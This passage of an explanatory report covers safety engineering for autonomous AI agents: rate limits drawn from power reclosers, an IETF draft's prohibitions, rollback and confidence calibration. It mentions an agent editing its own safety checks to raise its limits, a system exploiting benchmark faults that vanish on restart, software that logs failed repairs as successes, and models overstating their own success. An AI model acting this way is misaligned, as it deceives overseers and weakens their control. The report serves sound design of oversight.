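A fourth attempt would send another surge of current through the line for a 5% chance of success. The same calculation could set the limit for an AI agent, using real data instead of these guesses for the share of faults that a given repair can fix at all and the success rate of each further try. Even the data for reclosers are unreliable. Wischkaemper and colleagues cite studies in which three reclosing attempts cleared up to 90% of faults, but warn that the newest of these studies are decades old.

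Engineers also nest these limits. A sectionalizer, a cheaper switch on a branch line, counts the trips of the recloser upstream. According to the engineering site EEPower, utilities typically set it one count below the recloser's limit, at three for a four-trip recloser. If the fault is on the branch, the sectionalizer opens after the third trip, while the line is dead, and the recloser then restores power to everyone else. Limits for AI agents could work the same way, so that one faulty charger uses up its own allowance long before it affects the fleet's.

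Sometimes the lockout itself fails. Wischkaemper and colleagues report that Texas A&M's monitoring project found 12 cases in which reclosers kept cycling dozens or hundreds of times. One tripped about 320 times in 22 minutes, six months after an episode of 740 operations. Another reached 1,100 operations. Each cycle sent fault current down the line again and risked starting a fire, and a recloser could perform more interruptions in minutes than many do in decades of service. The cause is probably a broken lockout mechanism in older hydraulic models.

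Twelve cases in 2,500 circuit-years of recording is about one per 200 years on a given circuit, so this failure is rare. But in most of the cases the owner did not know it had happened, which should worry designers of other systems. The device that failed was also the one counting the trips, and most hydraulic reclosers send no reports. A rate limiter that runs inside the agent's own program has the same weakness, unless a separate system also monitors the count.

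A circuit breaker may also close and open endlessly if it receives orders to do both at the same time, which engineers call pumping. Schneider Electric's *What is meant by Anti-pumping function in closing the Circuit breaker?* describes a remedy in which the breaker, after opening, stays open until the closing order ends. It then needs a new order to close.

When two controllers conflict, an anti-pumping rule works better than a rate limit. A limit of three actions in five minutes would slow the conflict over the site's power limit to 864 rounds a day, while an anti-pumping rule would end it after one. In software, the rule would bar an agent from repeating an action that another controller has reversed until the agent has a new reason to act. This requires somebody to decide in advance which controller prevails. For a breaker, the decision is easy because open is the safer position.

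Breakers also have a limit based on what the hardware can withstand. Schneider Electric, citing the IEC's standard for high-voltage breakers, gives the rated operating sequence as O – t – CO – t′ – CO, where O is an opening, CO is a closing followed immediately by an opening, and t and t′ are waiting times. For a breaker that recloses rapidly, t is 0.3 seconds and t′ is 3 minutes, or alternatively 1 minute or 15 seconds. Such a breaker must be able to interrupt a short circuit three times in slightly over 3 minutes, or in slightly over 15 seconds with the shortest wait. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 13118* (1991), which reproduces the IEC's 1987 text, has the same sequence and nearly the same times.

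The rated sequence specifies what the breaker can do, and engineers have to choose reclosing settings that respect it. Manufacturers test breakers against this sequence, and Schneider Electric used the fastest version, with waits of 0.3 and 15 seconds. The numbers resemble Auralink's three in five minutes, but no comparable test supports Cherifi's figure.

### The IETF draft

The most detailed set of limits for AI agents comes from computer networking. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes rules for LLM-based agents that repair routers and switches. Smith and Pai submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

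The IETF's official record lists this document as an individual draft, which means that no working group had adopted it, and it is not a standard. Drafts lapse after six months. This one, dated 25 March 2026, gives two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September, and both have passed. No revised version seems to have appeared.

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repair actions per hour, all targets | 5 | 20 |
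| Actions on one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions on one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Retries for one anomaly before a person takes over | 3 | 5 |
| Queries to the AI service per hour | 20 | 60 |

A target is a single resource, such as one network interface or one connection to a neighbouring router. The limit covers all actions on a target, so nobody has to decide which actions are similar. Three actions a day is 288 times stricter than Auralink's 864. Smith and Pai do not derive their figures from data either, but theirs err on the side of caution.

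The draft also requires the agent to work out its recent total from time stamps in a stored log, because a restart would wipe a counter held in memory. If the agent cannot read the log, it should assume that it has used up its allowance. When the retries run out, the case goes to a person, and the agent may not try the same repair again unless that person permits it or the fault clears and later returns. This rule is a software version of recloser lockout, and Auralink's printed procedures contain nothing similar.

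The draft still doesn't limit the total number of changes across a fleet. Its hourly limit covers "all targets", but an agent may act only on the device it runs on or the one the operator has assigned it to. If ten thousand routers each had their own agent at the default setting, they could make 50,000 changes in the first hour.

For some actions, even one is too many. Smith and Pai list ten absolute prohibitions, which neither the AI's recommendation nor an operator's override can lift. The agent must never:

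1. delete a section of a device's configuration;
2. change routing policy or route filters;
3. change the numbers that identify networks in BGP, the protocol that routes traffic between networks;
4. shut down all interfaces at once;
5. change the settings for management access;
6. disable or alter authentication or authorisation;
7. modify its own rules or safety checks;
8. run arbitrary commands;
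9. send configurations, credentials or network maps to outside services other than the approved ones;
10. operate without a working log.

Several of these actions would defeat the other safeguards. An agent that shuts down every interface or breaks management access may leave nobody able to reach the device to reverse the change. An agent that can edit its own rules can raise its rate limit. The ban is stricter than Cherifi's critical tier, where a person can still order the action.

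### When an emergency needs many actions

The main objection to rate limits is that an emergency may require many fast actions, and a limit set for ordinary days would then block the most important ones. For example, if a mobile network fails and comes back, 1,000 chargers may need to reconnect at once. Under a fleet cap of 20 actions every five minutes, the last charger would wait more than four hours.

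Relays and interlocks handle the fastest emergency actions, so the agent's rate limit does not delay them.

Smith and Pai also argue that an agent should not act during a widespread disturbance. When a link fails, routers exchange messages and work out new paths by themselves, and extra changes can disrupt that process. The draft therefore bars all repairs when two or more critical routing anomalies appear in the same round of measurements. This also makes up a little for the missing fleet cap, since each device can detect signs of a wider problem without a shared counter. They judge that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one, which is plausible for a router but much less so for a reactor that is minutes from a trip.

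In cases like the 1,000 chargers, a better approach is to raise the limit as evidence comes in. The agent first reconnects 20 chargers and checks them. At Cherifi's success rate of 94.7%, about one should fail. If failures are independent, five or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 batches, so the agent should then stop and call a person. With fewer failures, the next batch could be 200, and the third could cover the rest. A bad update would still do little damage, and a genuine mass recovery would take minutes. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme on Auralink.

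Designers can also exempt actions that increase safety, such as an orderly shutdown. But disconnecting equipment can also do harm. In hot, dry and windy weather, some American utilities set their reclosers to trip instantly and not reclose, which in effect reduces the limit on reclosing to zero. Wischkaemper and colleagues describe a failing cable fitting that produced 79 brief surges over six and a half months, none of which required a switch to open. Three occurred while the fire-weather settings were on, and each of those cut off power to 1,900 customers. The utility's procedure required crews to patrol the line before restoring power, although there was nothing for them to find.

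The objection is strongest where stopping is itself dangerous. A charger left offline when Auralink reaches its limit, or a line left dead when a recloser reaches its limit, is a nuisance that can wait for a technician. A chemical plant cannot be left waiting in this way unless it is shut down, and a supervisor that has used up its allowed actions on needless adjustments cannot act in a later emergency. Reserving some actions for alarms would help, provided that the agent cannot decide for itself what counts as an alarm.

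## How does automatic rollback work, and when does it fail to restore the system?

A rate limit caps the number of wrong actions but does not undo their effects. Rollback should undo them, but few AI agents support it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods and keep a memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

A complete cycle has five steps:

1. Record a checkpoint that includes everything the action could change, and confirm that the record is complete.
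2. Carry out the action.
3. Wait for its effects to appear.
4. Verify that the system has reached the expected state.
5. Keep the change if verification passes, or restore the checkpoint if it fails.

Firmware updates are a good example of a reliable checkpoint. Cherifi says Auralink patches chargers with dual-bank firmware, which gives each charger room for two versions. The new version goes into the spare bank and leaves the old one untouched, so the charger can return to the old version even if the new one does not run at all.

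### Choosing the wait and the test

The wait before deciding whether to roll back must be long enough for a bad effect to show up in the measurements, but short enough to leave time for the rollback. If the effect takes time L to show up, the rollback takes time R, and the damage becomes permanent after time D, then rollback can work only if L + R is less than D, and the wait must be between L and D − R.

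Automatic rollback is easy for a lost data connection, because reconnecting usually takes less than a minute and a few more minutes offline do no damage. It is much harder in a chemical plant. In one simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, the stripper ran empty 6.9 hours after the AI's last action. A check half an hour after that action might have found nothing wrong, and by the time the liquid level was clearly abnormal, restoring the old set points might not have kept the stripper from running empty.

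The verification test can also be wrong. If it passes a bad change, the system keeps the change and closes the case, and the next checkpoint saves the bad state as the one to restore. If it fails a change that worked, the system reverses it, which brings back the original fault and uses up another attempt.

Stricter tests reduce false passes but cause more false failures. At Cherifi's success rate of 94.7%, 53 of every 1,000 reconnections fail. If a check wrongly passes 20% of the failed reconnections and wrongly rejects 3% of the successful ones (both percentages are invented), it produces about 11 false passes and 28 false failures. Requiring three independent checks of this quality to pass reduces the false passes to about 0.4 but raises the false failures to about 83. The stricter test is worth using only if a false pass does more than about five times as much harm as a false failure.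 That is likely for a wrong power limit, but doubtful for a reconnection, where a false pass leaves one charger offline until somebody notices.

### Auralink's printed procedure

Cherifi promises "automatic reversion on verification failure" for every autonomous action, but the printed procedure, Algorithm 7, does not do this. It records the charger's state as a checkpoint, then runs the playbook's steps in order. It restores the checkpoint only if the playbook runs out of time, or if a step fails and the playbook's failure setting is "rollback". After the last step, it verifies the result. If verification fails, it runs the playbook again without restoring the checkpoint, and when no retries remain, it returns "Success".

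The reconnection playbook, for example, closes the old connection and clears the stored connection data before the charger tries to set up a new encrypted connection. If the central system's security certificate has expired, that attempt fails. The playbook is set to call an operator on failure, so Algorithm 7 skips the rollback.

Suppose every step seems to work, but the connection drops again seconds later and the final verification fails. Algorithm 7 then starts over. If the retry begins at the first line, it records a new checkpoint containing whatever the failed attempt left behind, and a later rollback would return the charger to that state instead of the original one. The playbook's "preserve_state" setting may exist to prevent this, but none of the printed procedures reads it. It is also unclear what the final verification checks, because Algorithm 7 compares the charger with the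 playbook's "expected state", and the printed playbook has no such field.

The main loop counts every playbook it runs as a success, so it never passes a failed step to the operator, even though the playbook calls for this. If 53 of 1,000 reconnections fail and the loop records 1,000 successes, the historical success rate will be 100% instead of 94.7%. That rate is one of the inputs to the confidence score, so the score for the next reconnection would be too high.

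The missing rollback hardly matters for this playbook, because restoring the checkpoint would only bring back a charger with a dead connection. But Algorithm 7 is the general procedure for running playbooks, and a playbook that adjusts a configuration parameter could leave a wrong value in place and count it as a success.

The real program may be stricter than the printed version. Cherifi says all the source code is open, but the paper describes the public repository as containing documentation, configuration files and evaluation tools, not the program that runs playbooks. Correcting the printed version would take three small changes: keep the first checkpoint, restore it before each retry, and return a failure if the last verification fails.

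### Undo and retry in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system that does restore the checkpoint before it tries again. STRATUS repairs cloud services, whose parts run on many machines. Separate LLM agents detect a failure, diagnose it and attempt a repair of up to 20 commands. The system then compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity, written μ, is a weighted sum:

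μ = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

If the whole service is down, the severity μ is infinite. STRATUS keeps a repair if μ has not risen and undoes it otherwise, a rule that Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. They prove that after any completed repair, kept or undone, μ is no higher than when the system first detected the fault. This follows because a kept repair has not raised μ, and undoing a repair returns the service to its state before that repair.

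The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time and that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. It depends mainly on the second assumption. To satisfy it, STRATUS refuses any command that it cannot reverse, or substitutes one that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A component called the undo agent keeps a stack of the changes and reverses the latest first, mechanically and without an LLM's judgement. The cloud platform makes this easier because it continually adjusts the running service to match a written description, so the undo agent only has to restore the old description. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult where an application has its own internal state or deals with outside systems.

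One experiment tested how much the undo step contributes, using GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved (of 13) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first undid the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the service in a worse state, which made the next attempt harder. The test covered only thirteen problems. It also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably need fewer attempts. Still, all three versions of the system used the same model, so the difference in their results is hard to attribute to anything but the retries and the undo.

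STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, but this result is weaker than it looks. In eight of the benchmark's problems, STRATUS took advantage of the fact that the artificial fault disappeared when the affected component restarted. A real configuration error would have come back. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, classes the STRATUS results as benchmark evidence and notes that every report of such agents in production comes from the operator that built the agent.

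The no-regression rule covers the states before and after a repair, but not those in between. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. This satisfies the rule, even though the service's users had a worse fault for a while. That may be acceptable for a website, but in a chemical plant an accident could happen during that time. The rule also allows a repair that achieves nothing to remain in place, and because severity is a sum, a large improvement in one part can hide a smaller deterioration in another.

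Undo-and-retry also conflicts with rate limits. STRATUS may retry nine times, and it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. At 20 commands per attempt, ten attempts at one fault could run 200 commands, not counting the undo commands. The default in Smith and Pai's networking draft is to call in a person after three retries.

### Compensating actions

Some actions can't be exactly reversed, but their effects can be remedied. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a way to use such remedies in databases, where a long transaction that locks its data until it finishes delays others that need the same data. Their saga replaces the long transaction with a chain of short ones, each paired with a compensating action that remedies its effects. If one transaction fails, the database runs the compensating actions for the completed ones in reverse order.

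*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI agents. RAC logs each action an agent takes. If the agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot book a car, RAC first retries the car, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it uses the logged reference numbers to cancel the hotel and then the flight. Fixed code runs this sequence, so the cancellations do not depend on what an LLM has kept in its context. An LLM may still choose the cancelling action if the developer has not specified one.

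Two of RAC's rules would be dangerous on safety-critical equipment. First, if RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the original action as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. STRATUS instead refuses in advance any action that has no compensating action. Second, if one compensating action fails, RAC's printed procedure reports an error and stops without undoing the remaining actions.

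Compensation usually leaves something behind, such as a cancellation fee. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility, and for this reason it separates exact restoration from compensation that leaves a limited, agreed difference. Even simple software actions can fall into the latter class. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table in a small database and then deleted it, an empty internal table remained.

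### Allowing only reversible actions

When an action has no adequate remedy, a designer can reserve it for people. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that does this when responding to intruders on a computer network. The system gathers information freely, takes reversible measures such as quarantining a mailbox after a second AI agent has checked the reasoning, and leaves irreversible measures to a person. It must also write a reversal script for every action it proposes.

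Reversible measures are not always easy to identify. Vallabhaneni and colleagues count cutting off a live session as reversible, although the user must log in again and may lose work. They count disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although reconnecting it may take seconds. That makes sense if they are concerned about harm to the business while the computer is disconnected, but then they are classifying measures by severity rather than reversibility. Elsewhere they require human approval for every infrastructure change, which leaves few actions in the middle group. They tested detection accuracy and speed but never ran a reversal script. Their trained policy had only five actions, four that gather evidence and one that ends the investigation.

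Waghmare and Sufi offer some evidence of how often such judgements differ. With AI help, they drafted labels for 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, they labelled only 31 exactly restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 ratings he gave, 75 matched the draft, 67 were less reversible and six were more reversible. Only two tools in the sample were rated exactly restorable after the review. The review cannot show which labels are right, because it relied on one reviewer who is also a co-author. But a designer who limits an agent to reversible actions should expect a second review to shorten the list of those actions.

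### Why a successful rollback may not be enough

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's internal state from the changes it has made to the world. A program can always delete the agent's latest notes, but it can reverse only some of the changes outside. Physical equipment is much harder to restore than notes. After a program restores a reactor's temperature set point, the controllers need time to cool the reactor, and any product that has already overheated stays spoiled.

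The checkpoint may also be out of date. In an example from *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an employee leaves a company after an agent has saved its state, and a rollback then restores a mailing list that still includes them. None of the systems the paper reviews has a general way to recheck every outside condition before restoring a checkpoint. On a charging site, an agent might record a limit of 150 kW before changing it. If the grid operator then cuts the site's allowance to 100 kW, rolling back to 150 kW would exceed the new allowance. A checkpoint can also be wrong from the start, like the drifted target that Rosenthal's safety gate fell back on.

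Rollback can erase changes that other people or programs have made since the checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the saved copy, which erased any edits somebody else had made after the agent's. The second restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third merged the versions, which worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a similar test on a database, deleting the table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the checkpoint would not have revealed the loss.

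STRATUS avoids this problem among its own agents by letting only one make changes at a time, but the lock does not stop an engineer who logs in separately from making changes at the same time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents act at once, rolling back one agent's actions may require taking the others' actions into account.

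Even when the old state is still the right one, getting back to it may be dangerous. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the initial state. This definition doesn't cover what happens along the way. An automatic rollback often reverses a set point quickly, which Alhazmi warned can make a chemical plant's liquid levels swing. Likewise, if an agent has reduced the power of 50 chargers to protect a site's supply, restoring them all at once could cause the overload it was trying to prevent.

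### Moving to a safe state instead

Moving a physical plant to a state that engineers have already shown to be safe is often better than restoring its previous state. An AI system often acts because the plant is already drifting towards a trip, so the previous state may have been part of the problem.

Chemical engineers have a method for this called safe parking. When a fault such as a stuck valve rules out normal operation, the control system moves the plant to a temporary operating point and holds it there until someone repairs the fault. The equipment that still works must be able to reach that point safely and stay there, and the repaired plant must be able to return to normal from it. Alhazmi's list of permitted actions included a similar measure, a prepared slowdown to the lowest stable production rate. The plant loses production while it is parked, and if no suitable point exists for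 a fault, it has to shut down.

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant while a simple, thoroughly analysed one stands by. Engineers work out in advance from which states the simple controller can still keep the plant safe, and a monitor switches to it before the plant leaves that set of states.

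If a tank's level can rise by at most 2 cm a minute and a simple controller needs five minutes to stop the rise, the controller must take over while at least 10 cm of space remains to be sure of preventing an overflow. If the monitor checks once a minute, the level could rise another 2 cm before the next check, so the monitor should switch to the controller as soon as the remaining space falls below 12 cm. A rollback triggered only by an overflow would come too late to prevent it.

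The safety argument for Simplex depends on the calculated set of safe states, the monitor and a switch that works in time, not on the complex controller's decisions, so that controller can be anything, even an LLM. The safe states are calculated from a model of the plant, so Simplex can still fail if the model is wrong. It also needs a simple controller that can control the plant. In the Tennessee Eastman plant, the full set of conventional controls fills this role.

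### Can the system roll this action back?

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration in software: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the change. For physical equipment, the third requirement has to cover physical effects such as heat and current, and designers need a fourth requirement that the old state and the way back to it are still safe.

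| Requirement | Changing a charger's connection time-out | Reducing a charger's power | Closing a circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of the earlier state | Yes | Yes for the setting | Only of the breaker's position |
| Agent can restore it alone | Yes, unless the change cuts off the agent | Yes | Usually |
| No outside effects yet | Usually, if the check comes soon | No, the car has received less energy | No, current flows at once |
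| Old state and way back still safe | Yes, if nobody has changed related settings | Only if the site still has the capacity | Not certain |
| Suitable for automatic rollback | Yes | Yes, with a small loss | No |

The configuration change passes as long as the agent can still reach the charger. An agent on a site computer with a wired link probably can, but one in a distant data centre might lose contact because of the setting it changed. In that case, the charger should store the checkpoint and restore it unless it receives a confirmation within a set time.

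Reversing a power reduction is closer to compensation. If an agent wrongly cuts a charger from 150 to 100 kW for 15 minutes, a car that could have used the full power receives 12.5 kWh less. Restoring the limit does not give that energy back, and the driver may already have left. The loss is small and has a known maximum, so an operator can accept it in advance. The agent should check the site's current capacity before raising the limit again, then increase the power gradually.

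Closing a breaker fails the test, even though the breaker can usually reopen in a fraction of a second. Current flows as soon as the contacts meet. If the line is damaged or somebody is working on it, the harm may be done before any verification can finish, so the time D in the earlier condition is close to zero. Reopening the breaker can stop further harm, but it cannot repair the line or undo an injury.

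## What can a model's confidence score show?

If an action cannot be undone, the decision to take it has to be right the first time. Auralink bases that decision on a confidence score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely a proposed repair is to succeed.

### How Auralink computes and uses its score

The score weighs five signs in favour of an action against five signs that it may fail.

| In favour | Against |
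|---|---|
| The technical documents closely match the case | The case is unlike anything in the training data |
| The action has fixed similar faults before | The action involves safety-critical parts |
| The model words its diagnosis without hedging | The diagnosis contains expressions of doubt |
| The charger's readings fit a known fault | The documents contradict each other |
| A second check by other models agrees, if switched on | Automatic actions at this station failed in the past 24 hours |

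For an action a and a diagnosis d, Cherifi gives the formula

C(a|d) = σ(w₀ + Σ wᵢφᵢ(a, d) − Σ vⱼψⱼ(a, d))

Each φ measures a sign in favour, and each ψ measures a sign against. The weights w and v determine how much each sign counts, and w₀ is a constant. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2.5 gives a score of 0.92. If the fault looks unfamiliar and this lowers the total by 1, the score falls to 0.82.

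Cherifi used logistic regression on 2,000 labelled cases, each pairing an action with its outcome, to find the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. In service, the score also depends on accurate records, but the printed software counts failed repairs as successes. Two of the ten signs measure only how the model words its diagnosis. The score falls when safety-critical parts are involved, but strong signs in favour could outweigh this, so the system relies on the separate ban to stop a high score from releasing a critical action.

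The score then falls into one of five bands:

| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Auralink acts and logs the action |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Auralink acts and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Auralink recommends the action and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | A person takes over, with full details of the case |
| Below 0.50 | A human expert has to handle the case |

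The printed main loop is stricter than this table. It acts only at 0.90 or above and passes everything else to a person.

Cherifi proposes setting the threshold for autonomous action at the lowest score where past actions with that score or higher had a failure rate within a chosen limit. This limits the average failure rate of those actions, but not the risk of each one. Suppose 900 actions scored 0.99 and 1% of them failed, while 100 actions scored 0.90 and 10% of them failed. The combined failure rate is 1.9%, so a threshold of 0.90 meets a 2% limit even though 10% of the actions at that score failed.

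### Calibration and its error measure

The thresholds make sense only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of the actions with a score of 0.90 succeed. Auralink adjusts its scores by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T:

C_calibrated = σ(ln(C/(1 − C)) / T)

Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes a score of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) to 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A T above 1 moves overconfident scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves underconfident scores away from it. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot make the system better at telling good repairs from bad ones.

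The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the remaining miscalibration. Actions are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and its success rate, weighted by the number of actions in the bin. In this invented example, 1,000 actions fall into three bins.

| Mean score | Actions | Success rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
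| 0.95 | 600 | 93.5% | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 77% | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.023, the value Cherifi also reports for Auralink, using 15 bins. On average, Auralink's scores therefore differ from the observed success rates by 2.3 percentage points. That is a good result, although the printed procedure measures the error on the same cases it used to choose T. Because T is the only number fitted, this probably understates the error only slightly.

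This error is an average, though, so it can hide a group of actions that always fail. With 15 equal bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and includes scores of both 0.94 and 0.99999. Suppose 1% of the actions in that bin are of a kind that always fails, and the rest succeed 96% of the time. The bin's success rate is then about 95%, and if its mean score is also 0.95, it adds nothing to the error. The measure also ignores severity, so a failed reconnection counts the same as a burnt-out battery. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic.

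A calibrated score can still be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a constant score. If 78% of all repairs succeed, a system that gives every repair a score of 0.78 is perfectly calibrated, but an operator cannot use the score to decide which repairs to stop.

Researchers measure this other ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores get 1. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) rescaled one coding model's success estimates. The rescaled estimates had an ECE of 0.01, less than half of Auralink's, but an AUROC of only 0.58. Cherifi reports no AUROC for Auralink.

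### Fifteen wrong actions a day

The example network's 390 automatic repairs a day (78% of 500 incidents) would include about 15 wrong ones, or about 5,400 a year.

This assumes that the reported false-positive rate of 3.8% is a share of autonomous actions. If it is a share of all incidents, the number rises to 19 a day. The paper attributes only 5% of unresolved incidents to a wrong diagnosis or action, which suggests a lower number of five or six a day.

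Human experts might do no better. Cherifi reports a 6% false-positive rate for them, or about 23 wrong actions on the same 390 incidents, but does not describe how that rate was obtained.

The number of actions matters most when a failure could hurt someone. At 390 a day, the network takes about 142,000 autonomous actions a year. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the operator should expect one or two accidents a year.

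### Why clean tests cannot rule out rare disasters

Suppose none of the 2,000 labelled cases involved an accident. If each action causes an accident with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no accident in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make this result less than 5% likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the upper limit on p is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

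| Cases without an accident | Highest accident rate still plausible | Accidents a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 670 | About 210 |
| 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | About 24 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.14 |

The 2,000 cases are therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 210 accidents a year. Calibration cannot solve this problem, because it only compares scores with recorded outcomes. Confirming that actions with a score of 0.99999 fail only once in 100,000 times requires observing hundreds of thousands of them.

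Two papers from 1993 made this argument about life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing ten copies at once should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

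Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a record with no failures. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the probability of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t), so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A much stronger claim requires a strong prior belief, which needs its own evidence. For example, an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours that a program will probably run for a million must essentially have believed it beforehand.

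An obvious reply is to test faster. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly, and Auralink seems to be one. Cherifi reports a median of 67 milliseconds from retrieving documents to choosing an action, so one site computer could make 300,000 simulated decisions in about six hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 20-year retrospective, that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

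But they added that it is then uncertain whether the simulator is accurate and whether the check correctly identifies failures. If nobody has modelled a contactor's contacts welding together, a simulated charger will pass 300,000 tests without that fault ever occurring.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that the test cases must also resemble real use. If many of them are variations on the same few faults, 2,000 cases may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Zhao also warns that a change to the software can invalidate the earlier evidence. Auralink retrains its model every week, and the example network takes about 2,730 autonomous actions in that time, so even a week without accidents could rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 910. Operators could carry over some evidence from the previous version, but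 only if they showed that the update had not changed the relevant behaviour.

Testers can reduce the number of cases they need by running dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice, then correcting for the difference. Zhao describes this technique, called importance sampling. It works well when engineers know which situations are dangerous, but much less well for accidents nobody has thought of.

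Another approach relies less on testing the complex system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* covers designs whose structure makes reliability simple to calculate. In one design, a complex system has a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers put the chance of any fault in the backup at 1 in 100, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. An interlock could be such a backup for an AI agent. Engineers would justify relying on it by analysing the interlock itself, regardless of the confidence score the agent gives its own action.

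### How well AI agents judge their own success

Several of Auralink's ten signs come from the language model's own output, and such models usually overestimate the quality of their own work. Kaddour and colleagues gave AI agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Mean estimate | Actual success rate |
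|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so they didn't distinguish the two any better than before.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model tested was overconfident, although most predicted which tasks they would solve somewhat better than chance. In one experiment, models could accept or decline programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet series, became more selective after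 seeing their own failures. But on longer tasks, the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. Auralink's on-site model, with 14 billion parameters, is closer in size to Qwen3.5-9B.

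Training a model on real outcomes helps calibrate its confidence scores. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict at each step whether its attempt at a simulated household task would succeed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A model that repairs chargers might similarly predict that payment faults are hard to fix but fail to detect that its current repair is going wrong.

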